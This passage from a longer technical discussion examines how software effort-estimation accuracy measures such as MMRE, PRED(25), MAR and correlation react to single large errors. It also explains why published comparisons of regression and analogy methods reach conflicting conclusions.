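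| Changed prediction | MMRE | PRED(25) | r | MAR (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 100% | 0.98 | 5.5 |
| 10-month project at 110 | 1.09 | 90% | 0.43 | 15.4 |
| 100-month project at 9 | 0.18 | 90% | 0.53 | 13.6 |
| 10-month project at 1,000 | 9.99 | 90% | −0.45 | 104.4 |

The two decimal slips are about equally serious. The first multiplies a prediction by ten, giving an error of 100 months, and the second divides a prediction by ten, giving an error of 91 months, so MAR is similar for both. But MMRE rises to 1.09 after the first slip and only to 0.18 after the second, because an error of 100 months on a 10-month project is an MRE of 10, while an error of 91 months on a 100-month project is an MRE of 0.91.

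An MMRE of 0.18 and a PRED(25) of 90% both meet the usual pass marks. A manager who looked only at these scores would conclude that the model was good, although it predicted 9 months for a project that took 100.

The 1,000-month prediction has the opposite effect. Nine of the ten predictions are still within 10% of the actual effort. The MMRE of 9.99 suggests that the model is usually wrong by a factor of eleven, and the correlation of −0.45 suggests that it tends to give large projects small predictions, but neither is true of the other nine projects.

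The effect of an error depends on the size of the project as well as the direction of the error. If the model predicts 200 months for the 100-month project, it overestimates by 100 months, as it did with the 110-month prediction, but MMRE rises only to 0.19 and r is still 0.87.

### How far one prediction can move each score

PRED gives each of the *n* projects in a test set a weight of 1/n, so changing one prediction can move the score by at most 1/n. That is 10 percentage points in the example and 1.3 points on the 77 Desharnais projects that most studies use.

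Changing one prediction moves MMRE by

(new MRE − old MRE) / n

An underestimate has an MRE of at most 1, so it can add at most 1/n to MMRE, or 0.10 in the example. One error can change PRED by at most the same amount. An overestimate can raise MMRE without limit. In Telecom1, which has 18 projects, one prediction of 5.5 times the actual effort gives an MMRE of 0.25 even if the other 17 predictions are perfect. If that one prediction were an underestimate instead, MMRE would be at most 0.056.

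MAR has a similar asymmetry. An overestimate can raise it without limit, while an underestimate can add at most the project's actual effort divided by n. But this limit grows with the project's actual effort, so a badly underestimated large project shows up in MAR much more than in MMRE.

Correlation needs a little more algebra. Let t be the prediction for one project, whose actual effort is a_k, and let t grow while the other predictions stay fixed. The numerator of r is Σ(a − A)(p − P), which equals Σ(a − A)p because the deviations of the actual values add up to zero. Only one term contains t, so for a very large t

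numerator ≈ (a_k − A) · t

The spread of the predictions can be written as Σp² − (Σp)²/n. When t is far larger than everything else, this is approximately

t² − t²/n = t²(1 − 1/n)

With S for the sum of squared deviations of the actual values, t cancels and r tends to

(a_k − A) / √( S(1 − 1/n) )

In the example, S is 8,250 and n is 10, so the denominator is 86.2. The limit is −45/86.2, or −0.52, for the 10-month project, −0.06 for the 50-month project and +0.52 for the 100-month project.

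This formula does not include the other nine predictions, so r ends up at the same value whether they are excellent or random. That value depends only on where the badly predicted project stands among the actual efforts, which is why a large overestimate of the largest project lowers r less than the same kind of overestimate of the smallest. Predicting 1,000 months for the 100-month project gives an r of 0.60.

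An underestimate can't lower r that much, because predicted effort can't be negative. If the model predicts zero effort for the 100-month project, r is 0.46 and MMRE is 0.19.

A larger test set dilutes one large error in PRED and MMRE, but it helps r less. Suppose the test set contains ten copies of the ten-project example, and the model predicts 1,000 months for just one of the 10-month projects. PRED(25) is 99% and MMRE is 1.09, so the error changes each by a tenth as much as before. But r is only 0.13, although 99 of the 100 predictions are within 10% and would give an r of 0.98 on their own. With a larger n, the limit that r approaches as the error increases is closer to zero.

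Two large errors can distort the measures more than one. If both decimal slips occur in the same ten-project test set, r falls to −0.01, MMRE is 1.17 and PRED(25) is 80%. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (2024) reports a similar experiment on 200 points whose original r was 0.231. The researchers placed one outlier at 5 on both axes, then added a second at every possible position between −5 and 5. The correlation ranged from 0.186 to 0.377, and 77% of the values differed from the original by more than 0.05. When the first outlier was at 5 on one axis and −5 on the other, r ranged from −0.003 to 0.191, so no position for the second outlier restored the original value.

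The usual warning that one large mistake can skew MMRE but hardly affect PRED therefore applies only to a large overestimate of a small project. A large underestimate of a big project hardly changes either measure, although it may be the more expensive mistake.

### Measures that resist a large error

Statisticians call a measure robust if a few extreme values can't change it much. MdMRE is the robust version of MMRE, and rank correlations are the usual robust substitutes for r. For comparison, the table also includes the mean absolute value of ln z, one of the corrections for MMRE's bias.

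| Changed prediction | MdMRE | Spearman | Kendall | Mean size of ln z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| 10-month project at 110 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 100-month project at 9 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 10-month project at 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

MdMRE stays at 0.10 because nine of the ten MREs are 0.10. If the errors were more varied, one bad prediction would usually move the median a little, to between its old value and the next MRE in the list.

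This resistance goes further than most users would want. If the model overestimated four of the ten projects by a factor of eleven, the MdMRE would still be 0.10. With a fifth such error, it would jump to 5.05. PRED(25) is also robust, but it would fall by 10 points with each failure, to 60% after four and 50% after five.

*Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes gentler ways to limit the effect of large errors when comparing economic forecasts. One is trimming, which discards the highest and lowest errors before taking the mean. The median is the extreme case, since it discards everything except the middle. Trimming one MRE from each end of the example leaves eight MREs of 0.10, so the trimmed mean is 0.10 whichever prediction has the large error.

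Winsorizing, the other method, replaces extreme values with a fixed limit and so keeps some information about them. Armstrong and Collopy used limits of 0.01 and 10 for the ratio of a forecast's error to the error of a naive forecast. If a researcher applied the same upper limit to MRE, the 1,000-month prediction would count as 10 instead of 99, and MMRE would be 1.09 instead of 9.99. The MRE of the 110-month prediction is already 10, so it would not change. The result depends largely on the choice of limit, and Armstrong and Collopy acknowledge that the proper limits are unclear.

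They needed a lower limit because they used a geometric mean, which a tiny error can distort as badly as a huge one. The geometric mean of the MREs in the example is 0.10, and the 1,000-month prediction raises it only to 0.20. But if the model predicts one project exactly right, the geometric mean drops to zero, a perfect score, even though the model is off by 10% on the other nine.

A measure that is less affected by large errors doesn't necessarily rank methods more consistently. Armstrong and Collopy tested this on 191 annual and quarterly series from the M-competition, a large contest between forecasting methods. They divided the series into five annual and five quarterly subsamples, ranked the methods in each, and checked how well the rankings agreed. To their surprise, the average correlation between rankings was 0.50 for MMRE and only 0.40 for MdMRE, which uses the median instead of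 the mean. The gap varied widely, with MdMRE much more consistent on annual forecasts six years ahead (0.79 against 0.30) and much less consistent on quarterly forecasts eight quarters ahead (0.22 against 0.61).

The most reliable measure in the test, at 0.70, was the percentage of series on which a method beat a naive forecast. Like PRED, it is a count that ignores the size of the errors. But its rankings agreed less with the consensus of all six measures (0.69) than those of MMRE (0.90) or MdMRE (0.89). The test supports using counts when data are scarce, though it covered forecasts of economic series, not effort models.

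Armstrong and Collopy also found medians of little use for adjusting a model, because improving most of the forecasts may not change the median error. Someone tuning an effort model on MdMRE would have the same problem and could make the worst predictions much worse without noticing.

#### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's r calculated on the values' ranks instead of the values themselves. The largest of ten predictions ranks tenth whether it is 110 months or 1,000 months, so Spearman's correlation is 0.42 in both cases.

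Spearman's coefficient is clearly better than Pearson's r for the 1,000-month prediction, but not for the decimal slips. After the two slips, Pearson's r is 0.43 and 0.53 respectively, while Spearman's is 0.42 and 0.43. Ranking limits how much the size of an error matters, but putting the smallest project last is a serious mistake in a list of ten.

The most that one bad prediction can do to a perfect ranking is easy to calculate. Moving the smallest project to the top shifts it by n − 1 places and shifts each of the others by one. The squared shifts add up to (n − 1)² + (n − 1), which is n(n − 1). Spearman's formula for data without ties is

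1 − 6 × (sum of squared shifts) / ( n(n² − 1) )

so the correlation falls from 1 to

1 − 6/(n + 1)

This is 0.45 with ten projects and 0.94 with 100. Rank correlation therefore gives real protection against one large error only when the test set is fairly large, and many effort data sets are not.

Kendall's correlation is the share of project pairs that the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The original model gets three of the 45 pairs wrong, which gives 42/45 − 3/45, or 0.87. After the slip to 110 months, the model puts the 10-month project in the wrong order with all nine others, so 12 pairs are wrong and the correlation falls to 0.47.

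Croux and Dehon, in *Robustness versus efficiency for nonparametric correlation measures*, put this on a general footing with the influence function, which gives the effect of adding a small amount of data at a chosen point. If x and y are the actual and predicted values, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, and ρ is the true correlation, the influence function of Pearson's r is

xy − ρ(x² + y²)/2

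Dividing by n gives the approximate change in r from one such point. For a test set of 100 projects in which one 10-month project is predicted to take 110 months, the formula gives a fall of 0.06, which matches the direct calculation (r falls from 0.98 to 0.92). The y² term grows without limit as the prediction y grows, but r can't fall below −1, so the formula only describes small changes. Croux and Dehon show that the influence functions for Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are bounded. Their formula for Spearman's, rescaled to be comparable with r, gives a maximum effect of about 3.1/n when the true correlation is zero and about 5.4/n when it is close to 1.

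Robust measures are usually less precise because they use less of the information in the data. Croux and Dehon found that this loss is modest for Spearman's and Kendall's correlations. If the data follow a two-dimensional bell curve with no outliers, both have an efficiency above 70%, so Spearman's correlation on 100 projects is about as precise as Pearson's on at least 70. In their simulations with 200 observations, replacing 5% of the observations with outliers made Pearson's r by far the least accurate measure. With more outliers, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations also became substantially less accurate.

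The quadrant correlation depends only on whether the two values in each pair fall on the same side of their respective medians. In the ten-project example it is 0.60 for the original model and stays there after each of the three errors. But 0.60 is low for a nearly perfect model, and Croux and Dehon found that the measure's average squared error was about twice that of r on clean data. No measure of correlation on a small test set is both highly precise and unaffected by one bad project.

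### How uncertain one error makes the score

Researchers usually report MMRE as a single number, but that number depends on which projects happened to be in the test set. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty. The researcher draws n projects at random from the n in the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some projects come up several times and others not at all. The researcher then computes MMRE on this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The bootstrap interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting values.

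The ten-project example shows how such intervals react to one large error, and its bootstrap is simple enough to work out exactly. The large error is a prediction of 110 for the 10-month project. Each resample consists of ten draws, and each draw has a 1-in-10 chance of picking that project.

| Times the bad project appears | Chance | MMRE | PRED(25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.10 | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 1.09 | 90% |
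| 2 | 19% | 2.08 | 80% |
| 3 | 6% | 3.07 | 70% |

Resamples with four or more appearances make up the remaining 1%. The 95% interval for MMRE runs from 0.10 to 3.07, a range that includes both excellent models and models far worse than predicting zero. The interval for PRED(25) is also wide, from 70% to 100%, but every value in it indicates a model that is at least fairly good. If the prediction for the 100-month project is 9, the interval for MMRE is only 0.10 to 0.34.

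A wide bootstrap interval is a useful warning that the score depends on one or two projects. A narrow interval doesn't show that large errors are unlikely, because the bootstrap can only reuse errors already in the test set. For the original predictions, every resample has an MMRE of exactly 0.10, so the interval has zero width and doesn't reflect the possibility of a large error on another project.

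A 2006 study by Menzies and colleagues, which combined several measures, found standard deviations of up to 649% in the errors of effort models on test sets of ten projects. One severe overestimate can produce a deviation that large, but underestimates can't. If nine projects have an MRE near zero and the tenth has an MRE of about 20, the standard deviation of the ten is about 650%. Such deviations make it very hard to show that one model is better than another.

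### Is the error noise or news?

One good reason to play down a single huge error is that the model may not have caused it. Armstrong and Collopy list recording mistakes as one source of outliers, and an associate who checked their analysis found a data entry error in it. A misplaced decimal point in a project's recorded effort would affect MMRE in much the same way as one in the prediction.

Even a genuine large error can decide a comparison when it shouldn't. In 1986 the economist Arnold Zellner argued that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in the M-competition because it had the lowest root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error). As Armstrong and Collopy recount, Chris Chatfield later re-examined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the rankings on this measure. A forecaster choosing a method for ordinary series would learn almost nothing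 from such a ranking.

Most users of an effort model want to know how far off the next estimate is likely to be. For a team with hundreds of small jobs, the best answer for the model with one 1,000-month prediction is still about 10%. The team would also notice that prediction and discard it, because similar jobs took 10 months. MdMRE or PRED is therefore more useful to such a team than MMRE.

The case against ignoring large errors is that some of them matter most. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, including estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what was budgeted. But the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, and the highest was 280, for a small job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. One project cost $8.7 billion,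 about 15% of the money spent on the whole sample. They name the American retailer Kmart and the British firm Auto Windscreens as companies that went bankrupt partly because they couldn't manage large IT projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that these disasters aren't outliers in the usual sense. They fitted a power law to the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimates. In a power law, extreme values get rarer at a steady rate instead of vanishing quickly as they do in a bell curve. With their exponent of 2.3, the chance that one of these projects exceeds x times its estimate is

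(x / 2)^(−1.3)

For a tenfold overrun this is about 12%, which makes such overruns about 1.3% of all projects. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the projects beyond ten times the estimate lay above the fitted curve. A test set of ten projects would contain a tenfold overrun only about one time in eight, so the test would probably miss it, though a firm that ran 50 projects would have a roughly even chance of having one.

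The power law also implies that the largest overrun keeps growing with sample size. By their formula, a sample ten times as large should have a largest overrun about six times as large. They also say that the average overrun cannot be calculated, because the exponent is below 2 for part of the extreme tail, which makes the mean infinite. This is less certain, because the main fit has a finite mean and the evidence for the fatter tail comes from far fewer projects. But even the main fit has an infinite variance, so a standard deviation calculated from a few dozen projects is a poor measure of the risk.

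They explain the power law by the way the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so that a problem in one part can spread to many others. If so, the same process produces both the small overruns and the disasters, and a researcher who deletes the disasters as noise removes part of what the data are about. They supported this explanation by simulating 5,000 projects, each with 300 components, in which one component overran and passed the problem on to the components connected to it. The results were compatible with a power law, though only just (p = 0.07). The simulation is weak support because they chose an initial overrun as large as 280 times the component's cost and gave two components very many connections. It shows only that chain reactions could produce such a pattern.

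The data are stronger than the explanation, and they may understate the problem, because only 29 of the 367 firms approached took part, probably the better-run ones, and the sample left out cancelled projects. But the estimates came from project budgets rather than effort models, so a model tested on the same projects could have a different pattern of errors. A separate analysis of effort overruns also favoured a power law, but it covered only 158 projects.

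Even someone who accepts this argument should not rely on MMRE. The $425,000 job cost 280 times its budget, but its MRE is only 0.996 because the budget was an underestimate. Another project cost only 0.14% of its estimate, which gives an MRE of about 700. In an average over 4,677 projects, the second project would add about 0.15 to MMRE and the first would add 0.0002.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reporting medians and quartiles instead of only means and standard deviations. This is slightly at odds with their warning about the tail, because a median of 1.0 correctly describes the typical project but doesn't show the extreme cases. They suggest adding boxplots, which show those cases individually.

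How much weight one large error should get depends on what the user stands to lose. If losses add up over many projects and the firm can absorb any one of them, each error should count in proportion to its size in months, as it does in MAR. If one failed project can ruin the firm, no average is enough, because accurate estimates on other projects can't make up for the one that bankrupts it. Such a firm should look first at the largest underestimate, which is 91 months when the model predicts 9 for the 100-month project.

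## When the measures disagree about which model is better

Measures can rank two models in opposite orders even when neither model makes a large error. In the ten-project example, the model that is off by 10% on every project has the better MMRE, but the one that is off by 5 months on every project has the better MAR.

A reversal like this can come from sampling noise, a real difference between the models, or a bias in one of the measures. Noise can be reduced by testing on more projects, a real difference requires a decision about which errors matter, and a biased measure needs to be replaced. Two reversals on real data show how hard it can be to tell these causes apart.

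### Three regressions on the Desharnais projects

Kitchenham and colleagues predicted the effort of the 81 Desharnais projects from their size in function points. They fitted one line by ordinary least squares, one by median regression, and one by least squares on the logarithms of size and effort.

| Model | MMRE | PRED(25) | Mean z | Standard deviation of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.697 | 42% | 1.463 | 1.289 |
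| Median regression | 0.652 | 42% | 1.384 | 1.206 |
| Least squares on logarithms | 0.599 | 37% | 1.251 | 1.090 |

The logarithmic model has the best MMRE and the worst PRED(25). The z values explain the first of these results. Since MRE is |z − 1|, MMRE is the sum of a part from overestimates and a part from underestimates, and the mean of z minus 1 is the difference between the same two parts. Solving for each gives

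part from overestimates = (MMRE + mean z − 1) / 2

part from underestimates = (MMRE − mean z + 1) / 2

| Model | From overestimates | From underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Median regression | 0.518 | 0.134 |
| Least squares on logarithms | 0.425 | 0.174 |

Compared with ordinary least squares, the logarithmic model has 0.155 less error from overestimates and 0.057 more from underestimates. This is because it estimates the geometric mean of effort for a given size, which is lower than the ordinary mean.

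Its smaller spread of z has the same cause. Multiplying all of a model's predictions by a constant multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation of z by that constant, so the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean stays the same. That ratio is 0.88 for ordinary least squares and 0.87 for each of the other two, so the three sets of z values are almost equally spread out relative to their means.

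Kitchenham and colleagues also ran paired tests, which compare two models' errors project by project. On the MREs, the logarithmic model was significantly better than the other two (p < 0.01). On the absolute residuals, no two models differed significantly. So the logarithmic model's lead in MMRE is unlikely to be chance, but it mostly reflects lower predictions rather than greater accuracy.

Dan Port and Marcel Korte, who studied the sampling error of both measures, replied that the models' 95% intervals for PRED(25) overlap. The standard error formula gives about 31% to 53% for the two models that scored 42%, and 27% to 48% for the logarithmic one. Port and Korte estimated that it would take at least 4,808 projects to separate the models on PRED(25). If the hit rates stay the same, the two intervals would stop overlapping at about 1,500 projects, which is still far more than the 81 in the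 data set.

Requiring that the intervals not overlap is too strict a test here, though, because the models predicted the same projects. A project that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, and comparing the models project by project cancels out this shared difficulty. That is why the paired tests on the MREs found a difference with only 81 projects. For PRED(25), a paired comparison uses only the projects that one model hits and the other misses. The logarithmic model had four fewer hits than ordinary least squares, so if there were 12 such projects, the split would be eight to four. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time. Port and Korte's conclusion about PRED(25) therefore still holds, even though their method overstates the number of projects needed.

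The Desharnais reversal probably has two causes. The logarithmic model led on MMRE because that measure favours low predictions, and chance could easily account for its deficit on the other measure. These results don't show that any of the three models is more accurate in hours.

### Analogy against regression on Telecom1

Shepperd and Schofield (1997) compared estimation by analogy with stepwise regression, which adds features one at a time and keeps those that help. On the 18 Telecom1 projects, analogy had an MMRE of 38.8% and regression had 85.6%, so they concluded that analogy was better. Shepperd and MacDonell (2012) reanalysed the same predictions and found that regression had a slightly lower mean absolute residual (MAR).

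| Method | MMRE | MdMRE | MAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 38.8% | 30.4% | 136.0 |
| Stepwise regression | 85.6% | 36.2% | 124.7 |
| Random guessing | 237.1% | not given | 269.2 |

One project contributes a lot to this disagreement. Analogy predicted an effort of 123 for the seventh project, which took about 1,115. (Shepperd and MacDonell print 992 as the actual effort, but that is the residual.) Because the prediction was too low, its MRE was only 89%. That error makes up 41% of analogy's MAR but only 13% of its MMRE.

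Regression's high MMRE probably also comes from a few projects. The median errors of the two methods are about six percentage points apart, so they did about equally well on a typical project. The gap in MMRE is 46.8 points, which over 18 projects is a difference of 8.4 in total MRE. Overestimating one small project by a factor of nine or ten could account for the whole gap.

Regression's lead in MAR is just as fragile. It totals about 200 units of effort over the 18 projects, much less than analogy's error on the seventh. If regression's error on that project was less than about 790, analogy had the lower MAR on the other 17.

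Shepperd and MacDonell compared the two sets of absolute residuals with a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in the other. They got p = 0.714 and concluded that there was very likely no difference between the methods. This conclusion is too strong, because a p-value is the chance of data at least this extreme if there is no difference, not the chance that there is no difference. Shepperd stresses this distinction in his 2025 retrospective. The test also treats the two sets of errors as if they came from different projects, which makes a real difference harder to detect. With only 18 projects, the test could miss a useful advantage for either method.

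The safer conclusion is that the 1997 ranking had no good support on this data set. The ranking rested on an MMRE gap that a few overestimates could produce, and the MAR result is too weak to establish the opposite ranking.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A researcher who has both models' predictions can check whether the difference between the models is noise, instead of only comparing two averages. One way is to subtract one model's error from the other's on each project and test whether the differences are consistently above or below zero. Another is to bootstrap the projects, keeping both predictions for each resampled project, and calculate an interval for the difference between the two scores rather than a separate interval for each.

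To check for bias, the researcher can rescale both models to the same target, such as a median z of 1, and score them again. The scaling constants should come from the projects used to build the models, because constants from the test projects would rely on information that is unavailable when the predictions are made. In the ten-project example, cutting every prediction by 9% improved the original model's MMRE. Rescaling both versions to a median z of 1 makes them identical, so the difference in MMRE disappears. This check only finds a bias that is roughly the same proportion on every project. To find a bias that varies with size, such as predicting too low only on large projects, the researcher needs to plot z against predicted effort.

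If the measures still disagree after both checks, each model is probably better on different projects. The model that misses by 5 months every time is better than the original model on the five largest projects, worse on the four smallest, and equal on the 50-month project. With ten projects, neither its better MAR nor its worse MMRE would be significant in a paired t-test. With 200 projects of the same sizes and errors, both would be, so more data would confirm the disagreement. A firm with mostly small jobs should choose the original model, and one whose budget depends on a few large jobs should choose the other.

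The noise check can also mislead. A paired test on the MREs checks whether one model's MREs are reliably lower, so with enough projects, a difference caused by bias in MRE will be significant, as happened with the logarithmic model on the Desharnais data. A significant result makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference, but it doesn't show that the measure is sensible.

### Why studies reach opposite conclusions

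The same problems occur on a larger scale when researchers combine published studies. Carolyn Mair and Martin Shepperd found 20 papers that compared analogy with regression. Nine favoured analogy, seven favoured regression and four found no clear difference. In *Looking at Comparisons of Regression and Analogy-based Software Project Cost Prediction*, they returned to a sample of 11 journal papers and nine conference papers to find out why results were inconsistent both between and within papers. A later review by Ali Idri and colleagues counted 36 results for analogy and four for regression. Shepperd suggests that the two reviews differ partly because his and Mair's counted papers, while Idri's counted each data set in each study separately.

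Myrtveit and colleagues tested whether the usual research procedure could produce such conflicts even when every study was done properly. They used the Finnish data set of 40 projects as a template and treated a formula fitted to it as the truth:

ln(effort) = 1.70 + 1.05 × ln(function points) + u

Here u is a random error with a standard deviation of 0.79. They drew 1,000 samples of 40 projects, with sizes spread evenly between 65 and 1,814 function points, and calculated each project's effort from the formula. In each sample, they compared two models by leaving out one project at a time, as the 1997 study had done.

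One model was a regression on logarithms, which has the same form as the true formula and so should be the better model. The other was estimation by analogy, which used the projects closest in size. For each measure, analogy used the number of neighbours that gave it the best score. This gave it an advantage, because the regression was fitted by least squares whatever the measure.

| Measure | Samples in which regression won |
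|---|---|
| MMRE | 0.6% |
| MAR | 84.6% |
| Mean balanced relative error | 91.9% |
| Mean MER | 97.2% |

Two researchers could therefore study projects from the same population, carry out the same procedure correctly, and disagree almost every time because one used MMRE and the other used mean MER. Even if both used MAR, they would disagree about 26% of the time, since each has a 15.4% chance of drawing a sample in which analogy scores better.

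Myrtveit and colleagues explain the MMRE result by its bias towards low predictions, but this doesn't fit the design they describe. A regression on logarithms predicts the median, which is 27% below the mean when σ is 0.79, while an average of similar projects predicts something close to the mean. Regression therefore gives the lower predictions and should have the lower MMRE. The expected MMRE is 0.78 for a model that predicts the median exactly and 1.12 for one that predicts the mean exactly, while the expected MER is 0.78 and 0.61 respectively. The published results for MMRE and mean MER would make more sense if they were swapped, so the paper may contain an error or leave out a step. Either way, the two measures ranked the models in opposite order in nearly every sample, which is the finding that matters for conflicting studies.

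Myrtveit and colleagues argue against preferring analogy on one sample and regression on another, because a manager's next project comes from the whole population and the manager needs the model that is best for that population. A study of 40 projects gives only weak evidence about which model that is.

Noise alone can't explain the published split, however. If all 20 papers had used MAR on samples from a population like the simulated one, about 17 would have favoured regression. The actual papers used different measures and data sets, and analogy may be better for some kinds of project. Researchers' preferences may also have contributed. Shepperd writes that he and Schofield had a preferred outcome in 1997, which may have subconsciously affected their analysis and reporting. They also counted which method scored better in 18 comparisons (two measures on nine data sets), so a tiny lead counted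 as much as a large one.

In their 1999 discussion paper, Kitchenham and colleagues had already shown how the ranking depends on the fitting method and the data. They simulated four data sets of 31 projects, two with roughly normal data and two with skewed data. In one of each pair, they created outliers by multiplying the effort of two random projects by ten. They fitted each set by least squares, robust regression and median regression, and scored the models on the same projects. The table gives the best method for each measure.

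| Simulated data | Best MMRE | Best mean MER | Best PRED(25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Median | Median | Least squares and robust (tie) |
| Normal with outliers | Median | Least squares | Robust |
| Skewed | Median | Least squares | All three (tie) |
| Skewed with outliers | Robust | Least squares | Median |

No method won outright on all three measures on any of the four data sets. Some of the wins were tiny. On the normal data with outliers, median regression beat robust regression on MMRE by 1.474 to 1.475, and robust regression's lead on PRED(25), 55% to 52%, came from one project. But least squares never had the best MMRE and had the best mean MER on three of the four sets, which is more than noise.

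In a blind test, Lesley Pickard produced the scores with the names of the methods and data sets removed, and Barbara Kitchenham tried to identify them. She identified all three methods but mixed up two of the four data sets. Least squares always gives residuals that add up to nearly zero, and median regression always gives a median z of 1, so anyone who knows the methods can recognise them from their scores. A comparison can therefore partly reflect which quantity each method was built to optimise, and a researcher who picks a measure close to that quantity favours that method.

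A different statistical test can make rankings more stable. Jalali (2008), in *Evaluation Bias in Effort Estimation*, compared 312 combinations of estimation methods on two collections of projects with COCOMO's features. Jalali blamed the unstable rankings on how researchers evaluated the methods and switched to the Mann-Whitney test, which limits the effect of one very large error because it uses only ranks. The rankings then stayed much the same whichever error measure (absolute residuals, MRE or MER), collection or random split of the data was used. The four top-ranked methods were all versions of Boehm's local calibration, which adjusts COCOMO's constants to an organisation's own past projects.

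This is good evidence that a few large errors cause much of the instability. It is weaker evidence that the four methods are the best, because the data were recorded in the form that COCOMO needs and a rank test does not show how large the worst errors are. A stable result can also be wrong. In the simulation by Myrtveit and colleagues, the most consistent measure selected the wrong model in 994 of 1,000 samples.

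## Reporting several measures together

Many researchers report several measures because two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The argument for doing so is that each measure loses different information, and the same error matters more to some readers than to others.

Every score loses information because it replaces a list of errors with one number. An MMRE of 0.10 could come from ten errors of 10%, or from nine perfect predictions and one that is double the actual value.

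Reporting several measures together can recover information that one of them loses, but not always. In the ten-project example, doubling every prediction leaves the correlation at 0.98 but cuts PRED(25) to 0%, so PRED shows an error that correlation misses. But none of MMRE, PRED, correlation and MAR shows whether predictions are too high or too low. Suppose one model predicts exactly 20% too much for every project and another exactly 20% too little. Both have an MMRE of 0.20, a PRED(25) of 100%, a correlation of 1.00 and a MAR of 11.0 person-months. For 550 person-months of work, a company would budget 660 with the first model and 440 with the second.

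Readers differ in which estimation errors matter most to them. In an example from Jørgensen, a firm estimates a job at 1,000 hours. If the job takes 3,000 hours, the MRE is 0.67. If it takes 590, the MRE is 0.69, so the estimate scores better on MMRE when the job takes three times as long as planned. Few managers would agree with that ranking, though a customer who had paid for 1,000 hours at a fixed price might. Shepperd and MacDonell likewise expect the choice of measure to depend on whether users want to avoid risk or minimise total error.

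A firm that knows its own costs can choose the score that reflects them and ignore the rest. The argument from costs therefore applies mainly to researchers, who don't know who will use their results. They could do better still by publishing the actual and predicted value for every project, which would let anyone calculate any score. Most effort data sets are small enough for this. The 1997 analogy study printed the Telecom1 data in full, so Shepperd and MacDonell could reanalyse the comparison 15 years later. They left out a data set from a 2002 study because it had kept growing and they doubted they could replicate the old results.

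### COSEEKMO's rules

Menzies and colleagues turned the idea of combining measures into a procedure in their 2006 study. Their tool, COSEEKMO, compares effort models in pairs and rejects the worse one by a fixed sequence of rules:

1. If a t-test finds a significant difference in MMRE, reject the model with the higher MMRE.
2. Otherwise, reject the model with the lower correlation.
3. If that doesn't separate them, reject the one whose errors have the larger standard deviation.
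4. Then reject the one with the lower PRED.
5. Finally, reject the one that uses more variables.

The ten-project example shows why one rule isn't enough. Suppose a copy of the original model predicts 110 months for the 10-month project and is otherwise identical. The two models' MREs are equal on nine projects and differ by 9.9 on the tenth. The mean difference and its standard error are both 0.99, so the t statistic is 1 and the p-value is about 0.3. A single error gives a t of 1 here whatever its size, because it raises the mean difference and the standard error in proportion. The t-test would therefore never reject the copy, but the correlation rule would, since r is 0.43 for the copy and 0.98 for the original.

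The order of the rules can also decide the result. Suppose the second model is the one that misses every project by 5 months, too high on the odd-numbered projects and too low on the even-numbered ones. The t-test again shows no significant difference. The second model has a correlation of 0.985, against 0.977 for the original, so a plain comparison of correlations would reject the original. If the tool applied PRED before correlation, it would instead reject the second model, whose PRED(25) is 90%, against 100% for the original.

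Menzies and colleagues adjusted the rules until they reproduced an analysis from 1981. This was a reasonable check that the tool behaved sensibly, but it doesn't validate the rules, because other rules in another order might have reproduced the same analysis, and the analysis itself might have been wrong. A stronger test would use simulated projects for which the best model is known, as Myrtveit and colleagues did for single measures.

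### Objections to using several measures

MMRE, MdMRE and PRED are all computed from the same MREs, so agreement among them only weakly confirms a result. An unusual project that distorts the MREs can distort all three.

Measures that share the same errors can still complement each other, though. *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* gives five such scores for an untuned model: an MMRE of 0.72, an MdMRE of 0.16, a mean MER of 0.75, a PRED(8) of 40% and a PRED(25) of 60%. The test set must have had about five projects, since the study held back 20% of 21. With five, it is possible to work out what went wrong:

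- The five MREs add up to 3.60. Two are at most 0.08 and the middle one is 0.16, so the remaining two add up to at least 3.28.
- An underestimate can't have an MRE above 1, so at least one of those two projects was an overestimate.
- The five MERs add up to 3.73, and the three good predictions account for at most 0.31 of that. An overestimate can't have a MER above 1, so the other project was an underestimate.

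The model therefore predicted more than three times the actual effort for one project and less than a third of it for another. No single score could show this, but five pairs of actual and predicted values would have shown it clearly.

Reporting several measures together doesn't cancel the bias in any of them. Suppose that effort is lognormal with a σ of 0.6, and compare a model that predicts the mean with one that predicts 20% less. The low model has the better MMRE (0.52 against 0.67), the better PRED(25) (33% against 31%) and the better MAR (45% of the mean effort against 47%). The correlations are equal. A company that budgeted with the low model would run a fifth short on average, though a reader might take its better scores as strong evidence in its favor. The usual reply is that the measures should appear side by side and not be combined into a verdict, but that works only if one of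 them shows the bias, as the mean residual would here.

Having several scores also makes it easier to pick a flattering one. If two models are equally good and a researcher compares them on three unrelated measures, each model has a 7 in 8 chance of leading on at least one. Real measures overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above a half. Shepperd, who had a preferred outcome in 1997, also admits to reporting the best result without showing how much results varied. Shepperd's remedies include registering the analysis in advance and analysing the data without knowing which method is which. Naming one main measure before the test, and reporting the others whatever they show, removes most of the temptation.

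### Naming the target first

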